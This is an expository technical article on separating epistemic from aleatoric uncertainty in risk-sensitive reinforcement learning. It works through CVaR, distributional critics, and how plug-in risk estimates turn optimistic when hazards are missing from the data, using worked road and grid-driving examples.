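# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

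## Two kinds of uncertainty and the tail of the return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent usually aims for the highest average reward. In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, it accepts a lower average to make its worst outcomes less bad. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) lists autonomous driving, HIV treatment and the timing of liver transplants among the applications, where a good average does little for the person who gets a bad outcome.

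To weigh its worst outcomes, an agent must learn from data to predict how outcomes vary. This is difficult because an outcome missing from the prediction may be impossible, or it may not have occurred yet in the recorded data.

### States, policies and returns

Most of the field works with the Markov decision process, which *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) sets out in textbook form. A state describes the situation at one moment (for a delivery van, its position, speed and the weather). An action is something the agent can do in that state. For each state and action, the process has fixed probabilities for the next state and the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a map from states to actions or to probabilities over actions.

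An episode is one run from start to finish. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Because the transitions are random, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes, so it has a distribution of returns. The tail is the lower end of that distribution.

### Chance and ignorance

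Suppose the van can take either of two roads. According to decades of records, ice covers the first road one day in ten, and half of the trips on icy days end in the ditch. Nobody has driven the second road.

On one road, a driver knows that each trip has a one in twenty chance of ending in a ditch, but not how today's trip will end. Another thousand trips would not make the next one safer. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the variation that remains even when the environment is fully known. On a second road, the driver does not know the chance of ending in a ditch, and a few trips would teach them a lot about it. This is epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance that more data can reduce. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to the randomness of the environment and epistemic uncertainty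 to the limited information the agent has gathered while learning.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use two thought experiments to separate aleatoric uncertainty, which they call "internal", from epistemic uncertainty, which they call "parametric". In the first, you run a policy many times on a single decision process, and the spread of the returns is aleatoric. In the second, you draw several processes from those you consider possible, run the same policy many times on each, and record only the average return for each process. The spread of these averages is epistemic.

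Real situations usually contain both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) describes an automated taxi that starts each day without knowing the traffic. It learns during the day which roads are busy, but traffic lights and pedestrians still delay it at random however much it learns. Very long journeys tend to happen when heavy traffic coincides with long waits at the lights, so a system that accounts for only one kind of uncertainty will underestimate the risk of them.

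### Conditional value at risk

If a safe arrival has a return of 10 and a trip into the ditch has a return of −90, the first road yields 10 with probability 0.95 and −90 with probability 0.05, so its mean return is 5.

The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the mean of the worst α share of returns. At α = 0.1 we need the worst tenth of all trips. The trips into the ditch make up only half of that tenth, and ordinary trips with a return of 10 fill the rest:

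(0.05 × (−90) + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = −40.

At α = 0.05 the CVaR is −90, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, 5.

A common shorthand defines CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the α-quantile, but, as Rigter and colleagues note, this definition is for continuous distributions. On the first road the 0.1-quantile is 10 and no return exceeds it, so the shorthand averages every return and gives 5, the risk-neutral mean. The general definition averages the quantiles from 0 up to α. Hau and colleagues use an equivalent formula without quantiles, in which CVaR is the largest value of z − E[max(z − Z, 0)]/α over all thresholds z, where Z is the return. In the example the best threshold is z = 10, and the formula again gives 10 − 5/0.1 = −40.

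CVaR also has a dual form, which much of the later argument relies on. In this form, CVaR is the lowest expected return that an adversary can produce if it may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α and the probabilities must still sum to one. At α = 0.1 the cap is a factor of ten, so the adversary raises the probability of the ditch from 0.05 to 0.5, leaves 0.5 for the safe arrival, and gets an expected return of 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40.

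Papers define CVaR using different conventions. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses costs, so its CVaR is the mean of the highest costs, and the agent minimises it. Other authors count α from the opposite end, so level 0.1 in one paper is level 0.9 in another. From here on, higher returns and higher CVaR are better, and α is the share of worst returns that CVaR averages, so a lower α means more caution.

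### Many plausible models

The calculations so far assumed that the probabilities were known. A model here is one complete description of the environment's probabilities, and an agent that does not know the environment has to consider several models.

A Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty about the model with a posterior over models. It starts with prior weights on the possible models. After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the model, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose the driver, judging from similar roads, considers two models of the second road possible: with weight 0.9 no trip ends in the ditch, and with weight 0.1 half of them do. One safe trip lowers the weight of the bad model from 0.1 to about 0.053, and five safe trips lower it to about 0.003. A single trip into the ditch raises it to 1. The driver's ignorance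 about this road therefore shrinks quickly with data.

The averaged model mixes the plausible models into a single distribution according to their posterior weights. Before anyone drives the second road, its averaged chance of the ditch is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the same as on the first road, and the CVaR at level 0.1 is −40 on both. A driver who will go once and trusts the weights is right to treat the roads as equal, since the odds for that trip are the same. But the average return on the first road is 5, while on the second it is either 10 or −40, depending on which model is correct. Averaging hides this difference, which matters as soon as the van makes a second trip. Rigter and colleagues keep track of it by including the history of observations in the state, so that the average changes as the agent learns.

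An exact posterior cannot be computed in practice for large neural networks, so practitioners use an ensemble, which is several networks trained for the same prediction, typically from different random starting weights. The networks should agree where data are plentiful, but little forces them to agree where data are missing, so their disagreement serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Five networks might put the chance of the ditch between 0.04 and 0.06 on the first road and between 0.01 and 0.6 on the second. Driving research currently uses this approach. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), for example, combines a CVaR objective with an ensemble, taking the divergence between the ensemble members as epistemic uncertainty and the variance of the predicted return distribution as aleatoric. However, an ensemble has no explicit prior,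 and its networks can all agree and still be wrong.

### How the two get confused

That predicted distribution comes from a distributional critic, a learned function that takes a state and an action and outputs a distribution of returns, whereas an ordinary critic outputs only the mean. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) examines three widely used distributional designs: C51 learns a probability for each point on a fixed grid of returns, QR-DQN learns the return at each of a fixed list of quantile levels, and IQN takes a quantile level as input and outputs the return at that level. With fifty quantiles, the CVaR at level 0.1 is roughly the mean of the lowest five.

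The true return distribution of a known environment represents aleatoric uncertainty, but a trained critic only estimates that distribution. Researchers commonly interpret the critic's output as aleatoric uncertainty too. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, write that the distribution over returns represents the aleatoric uncertainty of the outcome, and *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) describes distributional reinforcement learning in similar terms. Computing a CVaR from the critic's output as though it were the true distribution gives a plug-in estimate, which can be wrong in two opposite ways.

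A critic's return distribution can fail to reflect epistemic uncertainty. If the second road looks much like the dry roads in the training data, the critic may well output a narrow distribution near 10 for it. The plug-in CVaR is then also near 10, so the road appears safer than the first one and the van takes it. The output alone can't show whether the road is safe or the network has extrapolated to a road no one has driven.

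*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) points out that a single network's quantiles are poorly determined far from the training data, so their variance mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty and is a poor measure of the latter. A critic might then spread its quantiles for the second road from −90 to 10 even though the road is dry all year. A risk-averse agent would keep avoiding the road as a gamble, when one or two trips would have shown that it isn't one.

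In a preprint, Prasad shows that a critic can predict a wide spread of returns where the actual return does not vary. Using a simplified version of the video game Breakout, he ran 2,000 simulated continuations for each of two actions from states where the ball was already lost. Every continuation ended with the same return, yet the critic predicted a wide distribution for each action, and the two distributions differed. States where the ball was already lost made up 14 of the 70 with the largest predicted trade-off in risk. Prasad attributes the spread to the training process, including learning targets that shift as the policy changes, so lack of data need not be the cause. A wide prediction may therefore reflect chance, ignorance or a by-product of training, and its width alone is not enough to determine which.

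### Why robustness does not settle the matter

CVaR might already protect against model error, since the adversary in its dual form alters probabilities and a mistaken model is one whose probabilities are wrong. Chow and colleagues made this idea exact for sequential decisions. They let an adversary multiply the transition probabilities at every step by factors whose product along any trajectory is at most a budget η. The worst expected return within that budget equals the CVaR at level 1/η.

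On the first road, the adversary with a budget of ten can multiply the chance of ice by five, from 0.1 to 0.5, and the chance of sliding on ice by two, from 0.5 to 1. Half of all trips then end in the ditch, and the mean is again −40. Because the steps share one budget, the adversary cannot cause the worst outcome at every step, so this approach is much less pessimistic than methods that allow that. Chow and colleagues concluded that CVaR could serve as a unified framework for variable outcomes and model errors.

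Hau and colleagues showed with a one-step counterexample that that paper's dynamic program, the recursive procedure for finding the best policy, can miss the optimum however finely one computes it. The recursion still gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy. The equivalence with a budgeted adversary also remains valid because it concerns a fixed policy.

The equivalence covers only perturbations that multiply the probabilities in the estimated distribution. If the fitted model gives the ditch on the second road a probability of zero, multiplying leaves it at zero, and the CVaR is 10 at every level of α. An estimate that is far too low is little better. If the model gives the ditch a probability of 0.001, then at α = 0.1 the adversary can raise it only to 0.01, for a CVaR of 9. If the true probability is 0.3, the true mean is −20 and the true CVaR is −90.

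Even when the true distribution is within the range the adversary can choose, the CVaR under the estimate is only a lower bound on the true mean, not on the true CVaR. If the estimated chance is 0.05 and the true chance is 0.5, the CVaR under the estimate is −40. This equals the van's true average return, but its worst tenth of trips all end at −90. The cap also stays at 1/α whether the estimate is based on ten trips or ten million.

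Mathematicians call the first restriction absolute continuity. It means that an event with probability zero under the reference distribution keeps probability zero under every distribution the adversary may choose. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) shows that the restriction also applies to two popular sets of alternative distributions, those within a fixed Kullback–Leibler or Pearson χ² divergence of the reference. Replacing CVaR's cap with either divergence limit would therefore still give the unseen outcome probability zero.

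*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the failure in a small driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, but its average return is still higher than that of the long, safe detour. The agents plan from a fixed dataset in which each hazardous cell appears k times. The agent that optimises CVaR under the estimated crash probabilities takes the short route if the dataset contains no crash, and switches to the detour only once the dataset has enough samples of the hazard. If the three cells are equally dangerous, a crash rate of 27% implies about 10% per cell, so with k = 5 roughly one dataset in five would contain no crash.

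Their alternative agent plans against a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions judged compatible with the data and given no weights. The set contains every crash probability under which the recorded data are not too unlikely compared with the best-fitting one. With a cut-off of 5%, the set includes all probabilities up to about 0.26 after ten crossings without a crash, and up to about 0.03 after a hundred. For a road nobody has driven, it runs from 0 to 1. The agent never crashed at any value of k. That is perhaps unsurprising in a toy problem where a safe detour is always available, but both agents pursue the same CVaR objective, so the comparison isolates the cause of the difference between them.

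## What a distributional critic learns where data are missing

If the training data contain no examples of a hazard, a distributional critic will often predict a tail without severe losses, even if training worked perfectly. The critic learns about danger only by comparing its predictions with recorded returns.

### The quantile regression loss

A quantile critic such as QR-DQN outputs one number per quantile level τ for each state and action. Let q be the number for one level and z a recorded return. Clements and colleagues give the quantile regression loss as τ(z − q) if z is above q and (1 − τ)(q − z) if z is below q.

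At τ = 0.1, a return above q adds 0.1 to the loss for each unit of distance, and a return below q adds 0.9. In training, each return above q therefore raises q slightly, and each return below lowers it nine times as much. These changes balance when nine returns fall above q for every one below, which makes q the 0.1-quantile. For any τ, the slope of the expected loss is the share of returns below q minus τ, so the loss is lowest where that share equals τ. On the van's icy road, where one trip in twenty returns −90 and the others return 10, q settles at −90 for every τ below 0.05 and at 10 for every τ above 0.05.

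C51 (2017) uses a fixed grid of returns. Its theory relied on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Stochastic gradient methods cannot in general minimise that distance, so C51 trained on a different loss. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) introduced QR-DQN, which gives a set of returns equal probability and learns their values instead of fixing them. Quantile regression does minimise the Wasserstein distance to the target. With a smoothed version of the loss, QR-DQN's median score on a suite of Atari games was 33% above C51's. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced IQN. Prasad still chose these three designs for his 2026 audit, although they are old by the field's standards.

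### The Bellman target

Deep critics usually learn from the Bellman target, r + γZ(s′, a′), rather than the complete return z, so they can update before an episode ends. The target adds the reward just received to the critic's own discounted prediction for the next state s′. The next action a′ is usually the one with the highest predicted mean. An older copy of the network supplies the prediction, so that the target does not shift with every update.

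Because the next action a′ maximises the mean return, the critic learns the return distribution of a risk-neutral policy. If an agent trains this way and then chooses actions by CVaR, it uses the tail of the return distribution for a policy it no longer follows. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* gives a small example in which such an agent always gets a return of 0, while a properly trained risk-averse agent always gets 1.

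Through the target, a guess about one action also affects the estimates for earlier actions. Suppose the van crosses a bridge, with a reward of −1, and then chooses between the icy road and a road nobody has driven. The recorded trips all took the icy road, which has a mean return of 5. If the critic extrapolates a return of 10 at every level for the undriven road, a′ is the undriven road, and with γ = 1 the target for the bridge is 9 at every level. Even if the van has crossed the bridge ten thousand times, further crossings only make the critic fit that 9 more exactly. An agent that learns by acting would soon drive the road and correct the mistake, but in offline reinforcement learning the agent has only a fixed dataset and can't do this.

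### Many samples, few samples, none

Quantile regression converges to the true quantiles when trained on many complete returns. The guarantee is weaker with Bellman targets. Prasad cites theoretical work showing that training can then settle on a distribution other than the true one. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes the variance of the learned distribution as converging to the aleatoric uncertainty, but convergence in the limit does not guarantee an accurate estimate for a state visited eight times.

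A distributional critic can learn a useful return distribution where data are plentiful. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, IQN agents drove a simulated truck through an intersection with a blocked view and sparse traffic. The risk-neutral agent collided in 10.8% of test episodes. An agent trained for CVaR at α = 0.5 slowed down before the blocked area and collided in 0.1%, but it took 24.0 seconds to cross on average, compared with 15.8 for the risk-neutral agent. Both agents trained for three million steps, and driving fast led to a collision about one time in ten, so the critic had many collisions to learn from.

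With few samples, the minimiser is the quantile of the recorded returns. After eight trips, the estimate at every level below 1/8 is the worst recorded return, even if the true distribution includes worse ones. If all eight trips went well, all fifty quantile estimates are 10. C51 behaves similarly because its loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the recorded frequencies, so a return that never occurred gets a probability close to zero.

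The critic outputs the same fifty numbers after eight clean trips as after eight thousand. Copying each of the eight returns into the dataset a thousand times doesn't change the average loss for any q, so the minimiser stays the same. Clements and colleagues show that minimising the quantile loss is equivalent to maximising a likelihood, and *Ensemble Quantile Networks* accordingly describes IQN's output as a maximum likelihood estimate that ignores epistemic uncertainty. The likelihood peaks in the same place after eight thousand clean trips as after eight, but the peak is much narrower, and the critic's output records only its position.

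The loss is a sum over recorded transitions, so a state-action pair that never occurs in the data contributes no term. In a table, the entries for that pair would keep their initial values. In a neural network, the outputs for that pair still change during training because all states share the same weights. Their final values depend on the architecture, the random starting weights and which visited states look similar. The network still returns fifty numbers for the pair, in the same format as for a road with decades of records.

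Even with unlimited data, QR-DQN can miss rare hazards. It estimates return quantiles at levels that are the midpoints of equal slices of the probability range, so with fifty quantiles the levels run 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99. A hazard with probability 0.001 lies below the lowest level, so the correct value for all fifty quantiles is the safe return. The hazard would affect these values only with more than 500 quantiles.

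### The arithmetic of an unseen hazard

If each visit ends in a crash with probability p, independently of the others, then n visits pass without a crash with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 0.43 for p = 0.1 and eight visits, and 0.37 for p = 0.001 and a thousand visits. When no crash occurs, the fitted distribution contains none, so the plug-in CVaR does not reflect the risk of one at any α. A 95% chance of recording at least one crash requires roughly 3/p visits, which is 29 for p = 0.1 and about 3,000 for p = 0.001.

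The error from omitting the crash depends on the crash's probability and severity. With the van's returns and p = 0.1, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is −90, but the estimate is 10. With p = 0.001, the true value is 9, close to the estimate. At the same probability, if the crash returned −9,000 instead of −90, the true value would be about −80, and the estimate would still be 10. Omitting a rare hazard can therefore cause a large error when the hazard is catastrophic, and avoiding catastrophes is a main reason for using CVaR.

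The recorded crash frequency is correct on average over many datasets, although for p = 0.001 and eight visits it is zero in 99.2% of them and 0.125 or more in the rest. The plug-in CVaR is biased, so its errors don't cancel out. For p = 0.1, eight visits and α = 0.1, it is 10 in the 43% of datasets without a crash and −90 in all others, because one crash in eight visits is a frequency above α. Its average over datasets is −47, while the true value is −90.

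The plug-in estimate of CVaR is too high on average, or at best correct, for any sample size, as long as the data are fair draws from the true distribution. In the threshold formula for CVaR, the estimate uses whichever threshold gives the largest value on the recorded sample. That value is at least as high as the sample value at the truly best threshold, which equals the true CVaR on average.

### Planning towards the gaps

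The optimism gets worse when a planner compares options. Suppose it can choose among ten risky roads, each with a crash probability of 0.1 and eight recorded trips, and a well-documented safe road that always returns 8. Each risky road has no recorded crashes in 43% of datasets, but at least one of the ten has none in 99.6% of datasets. The planner then chooses a road with no recorded crashes, because its estimated return is 10 at every quantile. The true mean on that road is 0, and the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is −90. This error becomes more likely as the number of risky roads grows.

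The same selection happens during training, because the Bellman target uses the next action with the highest predicted mean. *ADDQ* (2025) finds that Q-learning overestimates values more where the noise is large or the samples are few. The target then passes the overestimate on to earlier states. A planner that ranks options only by the tail of their predicted returns directly favors those whose bad returns are missing from the data. For example, a road's predicted tail is best when the data contain no accidents on it.

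### A driving grid with three agents

The failure can be measured in the driving task of Löhr and colleagues. A car moves on a grid of 11 by 13 cells, 64 of them free. Six of the free cells form a hazard, three rows deep and two columns wide, across the direct road. Entering a hazard cell causes a crash with probability 0.1. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive, and reaching the goal adds 40. The direct route takes 8 steps, three of them into hazard cells, and has a mean return of 20.4, while the detour takes 26 steps and always has a return of 14. About 27% of drives on the direct route end in a crash, so the worst tenth are all crashes and the route's CVaR at α = 0.1 is negative.

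Three agents planned offline from datasets with a thousand clean observations of every ordinary cell and k observations of every hazard cell, for eleven values of k from 1 to 50. The plug-in CVaR agent and the agent that plans against a credal set (the credal agent) both used α = 0.1, and the third agent maximised the mean return under the recorded crash frequencies. For each k, the agents planned routes from 150 datasets and drove each route a thousand times under the true probabilities.

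The mean-maximising agent drove into the hazard at every k and crashed on 27% of drives. Its average return was 19.1, lower than the 20.4 it would have earned by always taking the direct route. At small k, it steered around hazard cells with a recorded crash, which in some datasets led it through a fourth hazard cell and in a few onto the detour. All six cells were equally dangerous, so the agent was choosing its route based on chance differences in the records. Driving through a fourth cell raised its chance of crashing to 34%.

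The plug-in CVaR agent drove into the hazard only while it was under-observed, and the credal agent never did.

The experiment used a 15% cut-off for the credal set, so after k visits to a cell without a crash, the set includes crash probabilities up to 1 − 0.15^(1/k). The table shows how slowly this upper limit falls as crash-free visits accumulate.

| Clean visits to each of the three cells | Probability of such a record | Highest compatible crash probability per cell | The same for the whole route |
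|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 50 | about 1 in 7 million | 0.04 | 0.11 |

After 20 clean visits, the bound of 0.09 is below the true probability of 0.1, so the set of compatible probabilities can exclude the true value. The agent is still safe because uncertainty accumulates over the route's three cells. Even after fifty clean visits to each cell, the route's worst-case crash probability is 0.11, which exceeds the worst tenth of drives that CVaR averages. The agent would therefore have taken the detour with any dataset the experiment could have produced, so its perfect record is a result of the chosen settings.

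The credal agent's caution protects it only when it knows an alternative much better, because uncertainty also accumulates along the detour. With a thousand crash-free observations of each ordinary cell, the highest crash probability compatible with the data is 0.0019 per cell, which adds up to 0.046 over the 25 cells between start and goal. Löhr and colleagues note that the agent prefers the detour only if these cells have enough observations. With a hundred observations each, the same calculation gives 0.38. The worst tenth of drives on the detour would then also be crashes, and they would happen later than on the direct road, after more step penalties. Under the experiment's own objective, the agent would therefore take the direct road into the hazard.

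A second experiment used a map of 100 by 120 cells with a belt of 329 hazard cells, each with a crash probability of 0.012. The direct route crosses twelve hazard cells, and about 13.5% of drives along it end in a crash. The plug-in CVaR agent took the direct route up to k = 67, still crossed the belt in 73% of datasets at k = 90, and was safe only from k = 167 onward. The credal agent took the detour from the first observation onward.

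Selection probably explains why the plug-in agent persisted for so long. At k = 67, a line of twelve cells chosen in advance would be free of recorded crashes in only about one dataset in 16,000. But the planner uses the records to choose its path, so it can go between the recorded crashes, through cells that are just as dangerous as the ones it avoids.

Neither map has a poorly observed area that is safe, so the experiment measures the benefits of the credal agent's caution much better than its drawbacks. If the six cells on the small map had been safe, the direct route would have returned 32, but the agent would still have taken the detour, which returns 14.

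### From a table to a deep network

The plug-in agent fails on the grid because the data contain no crash. It finds the exact optimum of its objective under the recorded frequencies, so better optimisation would not help. With a deep critic, approximation error or moving targets could also explain the failure, but neither is present here.

But the table is also a special case, because each cell has its own visit count and the possible outcomes are known in advance. A deep critic with continuous inputs may never receive exactly the same state twice. The credal agent can account for a crash before one happens because the crash and its penalty are already in the model. If a return of −90 has never occurred, a critic that learns returns from data leaves it out of the distribution or, in C51, assigns almost no probability to that grid point.

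Generalisation could make a deep critic better or worse than the tabular one. If the six hazard cells look alike, a network can pool their data. At k = 8 it would then learn from 48 visits, and only 0.6% of datasets would have no crash among them. If a hazard looks like ordinary road, the network can pool it with thousands of safe cells and dilute the few crashes in the data.

Löhr and colleagues tested neural networks on a one-step problem, a simulated triage in which the worst mistake is to send home a patient with sepsis. One group of patients had unusual symptoms, and almost all its training examples were healthy. The researchers varied the number of septic examples in this group from 0 to 120. A network trained to minimise CVaR avoided the catastrophic decisions whenever the data contained any of these septic examples. With none, it failed like a network trained on the average cost.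 So risk-averse training also fails in a small network when the hazard is missing from the data, although this problem has no sequence of states and no Bellman target.

Prasad provides the most detailed measurements of deep distributional critics in sequential tasks, but only for states the trained agents visited. He trained 33 agents on three simplified Atari games, ranked the states by how strongly the critic predicted a trade-off in risk between its two best actions, and checked a sample of them by simulation. Among the top 2% of the ranking, the simulations refuted between 40% and 95% of the predicted trade-offs, depending on the critic and the game, and confirmed none. Training for CVaR did not help, and averaging five critics helped only somewhat. In a control environment where the agent could see the size of each gamble, the same check confirmed 97% of the predicted trade-offs, so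 the method can detect real risk and a critic can learn it.

In most of these errors, the critic predicted a risk that did not exist. Ranking states by predicted risk selects the largest overestimates, just as a planner's search for safe routes selects places where the critic has missed a hazard. The games also seem to contain few real trade-offs large enough to detect, so the audit had little chance of catching a critic that missed one. The effect on decisions varied by game. In the highest-ranked states of Breakout, choosing by the QR-DQN critic's CVaR at α = 0.1 found the truly safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, the corresponding figures were 34% and 63%.

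*Ensemble Quantile Networks* comes closer to the case of missing data. Its agents trained among cars driving at up to 15 m/s and then met cars driving at up to 25 m/s. They had a clear view of the intersection, so chance played little part. An agent using an ensemble of ten ordinary critics collided much more often as the traffic got faster, in one case pulling out in front of a car approaching at 23 m/s. When the agent was made to stop whenever its critics disagreed too much, collisions dropped to almost zero, though more drives ran out of time. An ensemble of quantile critics also avoided the rise in collisions when the limit on disagreement was strict enough.

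The test counted collisions but did not compare predicted returns with true ones, and it did not evaluate an IQN critic on its own. The predictions for fast traffic were clearly misleading, but the collision counts cannot show whether the tails of the critics' predicted distributions were too mild, too severe or in the wrong place. Restarting the simulator from those fast-traffic states and comparing the returns with the predicted quantiles, as Prasad did for familiar states, would answer this directly.

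## Splitting the predicted spread into chance and ignorance

An ensemble's predictions vary both within each critic and from one critic to the next. Researchers use this to divide the total variance into a part for chance and a part for ignorance, which they cannot do with a single critic's output. The two common ways of dividing the variance can give different answers for the same critics.

### The law of total variance

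Let M be the unknown model of the environment and Z the return. The law of total variance states that

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | M)] + Var(E[Z | M]).

The first term, the average variance within the models, is the spread due to chance, and the second, the variance of the models' means, is the spread due to ignorance.

Within one model M, E[Z² | M] = Var(Z | M) + E[Z | M]². Averaging over models gives E[Z²] = E[Var(Z | M)] + E[E[Z | M]²]. Subtracting E[Z]² from both sides turns the left side into Var(Z). The last term on the right becomes the variance of the models' means, because E[Z] is the average of those means.

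For the van's undriven road, the accident-free model has weight 0.9 and the model where half the trips end in the ditch has weight 0.1. The variance of the return is 0 in the first model and 2,500 in the second, so the weighted average is 250, which is the part due to chance. The mean returns are 10 and −40, and their weighted variance is 225, which is the part due to ignorance. The total is 475. The icy road has the same total, but its probabilities are known, so all 475 is due to chance. The split therefore distinguishes two roads that look the same under the averaged model.

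*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applied the law of total variance to neural networks. The network in the paper has a posterior over its weights and an extra random input that lets it represent noisy outcomes. The random input and the observation noise produce the chance part, and the uncertain weights produce the ignorance part. The paper also measured ignorance using entropy instead of variance, by taking the entropy of the overall prediction and subtracting the average entropy that remains once the weights are fixed. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) describe the method as measuring total uncertainty and chance, and treating the remainder as ignorance.

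A network's design can partly determine how the variance formula divides chance from ignorance, before the network sees any data. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) derives the formula again for a new kind of network, but its experiments fix the noise variance at one constant for all inputs. Any change in total variance from one input to another then counts as ignorance, whatever its cause. In a network with a single fixed set of weights, only the chance term remains, as *Bayesian Evidential Deep Learning with PAC Regularization* (2019) points out.

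### The same law, quantile by quantile

The outputs of several quantile critics form a table with a row for each critic and a column for each quantile level. The law of total variance holds for any grouping of the entries. Grouping them by row gives the split above, called the split by critic, with the average variance within critics as chance and the variance of the critics' means as ignorance.

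Clements and colleagues grouped the entries by column. If yᵢ is the value that a network predicts at level i, and θ stands for the network's weights, their definitions are

ignorance = Eᵢ[Var_θ(yᵢ)] and chance = Varᵢ(E_θ[yᵢ]).

To split the spread by quantile, you measure ignorance by taking the variance across networks at each quantile level and averaging it over the levels. You measure chance by averaging the networks' predictions at each level and taking the variance of those averages.

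Suppose critic A predicts the quantiles (4, 6) and critic B predicts (0, 10). Both have a mean of 5. Their variances are 1 and 25, which average 13, so the split by critic gives 13 for chance and 0 for ignorance. The critics predict 4 and 0 at the lower quantile level and 6 and 10 at the upper, with a variance of 4 at each level. The averages at the two levels are 2 and 8, which have a variance of 9.

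| | Chance | Ignorance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by critic | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Split by quantile | 9 | 4 | 13 |

Only the split by quantile counts A and B's disagreement about the tail as ignorance. The 4 that moves from chance to ignorance measures their disagreement about the shape of the distribution, meaning how far each quantile lies from its own critic's mean. It can't be negative, so the split by quantile never gives less ignorance than the split by critic.

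That does not make it the correct split. In the split by critic, chance has a clear meaning. It is the variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned which model was true. For the undriven road this is 250, the weighted average of a variance of 0 under one model and 2,500 under the other. In the split by quantile, the weighted average of the two models' quantiles is 0 at every level below 0.5 and 10 at every level above, so the chance part is only 25 and ignorance is 450. A variance of 25 describes a road where half the trips return 0 and half return 10, but neither model allows a return of 0.

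The split by quantile works better for networks that have seen no data, where Clements and colleagues require all the uncertainty to be ignorance. An untrained network's fifty outputs are arbitrary numbers around zero. If they are independent, the split by critic assigns 98% of the variance to chance, because the scatter among each network's outputs looks like a distribution of returns and the networks' means hardly differ. The split by quantile assigns all of the variance to ignorance, because each output averages zero over many networks.

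The right way to split the predicted spread depends on how the split will be used. An agent that optimises CVaR needs a measure of how much its critics disagree about the tail, and the variance of the critics' means can be zero even when they do disagree there.

### Estimates from one network and from two

Clements and colleagues also proved that the quantile variance of a single network is a biased measure of chance under their definition. This variance is the squared difference between the network's prediction at a quantile level and its own mean, averaged over all levels. At each level, the posterior average of the squared difference equals the square of the average difference plus the variance of the difference. Averaged over levels, the first term is the chance term and the second is the bias, which is positive whenever the networks disagree about the distribution's shape.

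In the example, a critic picked at random has a quantile variance of 1 or 25. The average is 13, which is 4 more than the chance term of 9 in the split by quantile. This bias disappears as the networks come to agree, so it tends to be largest where data are scarce. In the split by critic, the chance term is 13, so there is no bias.

Training a large ensemble takes a lot of computation, so "Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning" estimates both parts from two networks. Half the average squared difference between the two networks' quantiles at the same level estimates ignorance, and the covariance of their quantiles across levels estimates chance. A single network's errors would inflate the variance of its own quantiles, but the two networks' errors are independent, so the products of those errors average to zero in the covariance.

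For critics A and B, these estimators give 8 for ignorance and 5 for chance, whereas the table has 4 and 9. They differ because the table's values are for a posterior made up of only A and B, while the estimators are designed for two random draws from a posterior. If A and B are the whole posterior, two independent draws give the same critic half the time, which makes the ignorance estimate 0. Averaged over all possible draws, the estimates match the table's 4 and 9.

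An estimate that is right on average can still be inaccurate in a particular state. The proof that the estimators' variance shrinks as the number of quantiles grows assumes that a network's outputs are uncorrelated, but in practice they share weights and training data. If a network's error shifts all of its quantiles by the same amount, fifty quantiles carry no more information than one. With normally distributed errors, the standard deviation of the ignorance estimate would then be about 1.4 times the quantity it estimates.

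Clements and colleagues tested this on a toy regression problem. With 10 neurons per hidden layer, the outputs were strongly correlated and the uncertainty estimates were poor. With 100 neurons, the estimates were close to those of an ensemble of 20 networks. This is encouraging, but toy regression lacks the Bellman targets and changing policy of reinforcement learning.

### UA-DQN and the windy cliff

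Their agent, UA-DQN (uncertainty-aware deep Q-network), uses the two parts for opposite purposes. A value network predicts the return quantiles, and two auxiliary networks supply the uncertainty estimates. For each action, the agent

1. takes the mean of the value network's quantiles,
2. subtracts λ times the standard deviation due to chance,
3. draws a random number from a normal distribution centred on the result, with a variance of β times the ignorance estimate.

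To explore with Thompson sampling, the agent draws a possible value for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. Draws for an unfamiliar action vary widely, so one is sometimes the highest and the agent tries that action.

Ignorance widens the range of values the agent might draw for an action, in both directions, but does not lower the centre of that range. An agent that can tolerate mistakes learns quickly this way, but the rule does not protect one that can't. The penalty for chance also uses the standard deviation of the whole distribution, so an unusually good outcome counts against an action as much as an equally unusual bad one.

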